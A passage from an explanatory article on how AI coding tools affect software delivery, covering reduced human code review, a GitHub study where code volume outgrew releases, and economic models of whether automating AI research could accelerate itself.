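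The company avoided much of this by automating more reviews. The share of requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. After the mandate, requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. This may partly reflect differences the study couldn't measure, such as how complicated the changes were.

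The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But counting reversals misses many defects, especially those that take months to cause trouble, so the data can't establish whether the company was right to shorten the wait by accepting less human scrutiny.

Programmers disagree about how much human review of code to keep. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people to stay accountable at every step. It quotes instructions that the company StrongDM gave its agents, which forbid human review of code. Removing a person from the sequence eliminates the wait for that person, which better chips could not do.

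### More code than releases

Review is one of several stages between writing code and getting it to users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

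| Measure of output | After adoption, relative to the matched developers |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The gain shrinks at every stage, and Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that each stage still needs. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25. This low value means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

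A simplified version of their model has one stage and gives code and human effort equal weight. With both starting at 1,

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, while ten times as much code, or even an unlimited amount, raises it by only 26%. The real model has several stages, and each adds a further loss.

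These figures count output and don't measure how long any task took. They also count all releases equally, although developers who write more code may put more into each one. But usage of the software doesn't suggest that the figures miss large gains. Across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users needed more time to find them.

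### Faster researchers and slow experiments

AI research is the case in which the choice between faster workers and more workers could matter most, because better AI could then speed up the research that produces the next models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard model of innovation, often written as

rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1−β).

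L is the amount of research labour and A is the efficiency of current algorithms. The exponent λ reflects how well researchers work in parallel, and β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find.

If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers produce improvements only 3.2 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. If the original group instead works ten times as fast, it produces improvements ten times as fast, provided that everything the researchers wait for speeds up as well.

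In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with fewer researchers than a present-day AI laboratory and much less time, but the same total computing. With a budget of 10 million H100-years, for example, a company with one year could use 10 million chips at once, while one with a week could use about 520 million. Someone who expects the company with less time to make much less progress should also expect automated researchers who think far faster than people to make much more. If those researchers fit 50 years of thinking into the same budget, they have 200,000 H100-years of computing for each year of thinking.

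The hurried company may do badly for reasons that have little bearing on how well the fast one would do. A training run doesn't finish 50 times sooner on 50 times as many chips, so the hurried company would struggle even if its researchers thought quickly. It would also have to use methods that people developed for a different balance between labour and computing. Fast researchers would face a new balance too, but they would have plenty of time to adapt.

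Another dispute is over which kind of computing is scarce. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that progress depends on a narrow range of ratios between labour and computing because, they argue, research has continued to advance while its computing has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model of 2012. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objects that the limit may be the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models. That number didn't grow with total computing, because the largest models grew too. If researchers had never been allowed to run anything larger than AlexNet, extra computing might have stopped helping.

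Cunningham and colleagues list computing for experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks. Laboratories often devote much of their computing to experiments, and if better AI is useful mainly when it can run more of them, a fixed supply of chips will limit its usefulness. Human labour could also remain a bottleneck if AI can't do every part of the research, for instance because it judges poorly which ideas to pursue. The computing needed to run the AI researchers could be another bottleneck.

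Waiting for experiments limits fast researchers much as waiting for tests limits a fast coding agent. But they could reduce the wait by thinking more about each experiment, catching mistakes before starting it, or finding a smaller one that answers the same question. If half of a laboratory's experiments currently fail because of avoidable errors, removing those errors would double the number of useful results from the same chips, but further gains would have to come from better experiments.

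Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers two such obstacles: a fixed amount of computing hardware can run only so many experiments in parallel, and each new generation of models may take months to train. It argues that both would slow progress but might not stop it from accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for acceleration that continues without more human researchers or more computing. It depends on elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Improvement accelerates if

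effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries + (effect of better AI on new discoveries × effect of better algorithms on AI) > 1.

If the first effect is 0.5 and the other two are 0.6 each, the total is 0.86, and the growth rate falls over time. A shortage of chips for experiments would lower the effect of better AI on new discoveries.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model capability. They estimate that each one-point gain on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% to meet the condition. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The calculation is rough, and the researchers say the effect has been growing recently, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 9% also relies on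 engineers' own reports, and in the GitHub data, coding activity rose much more than finished releases did.
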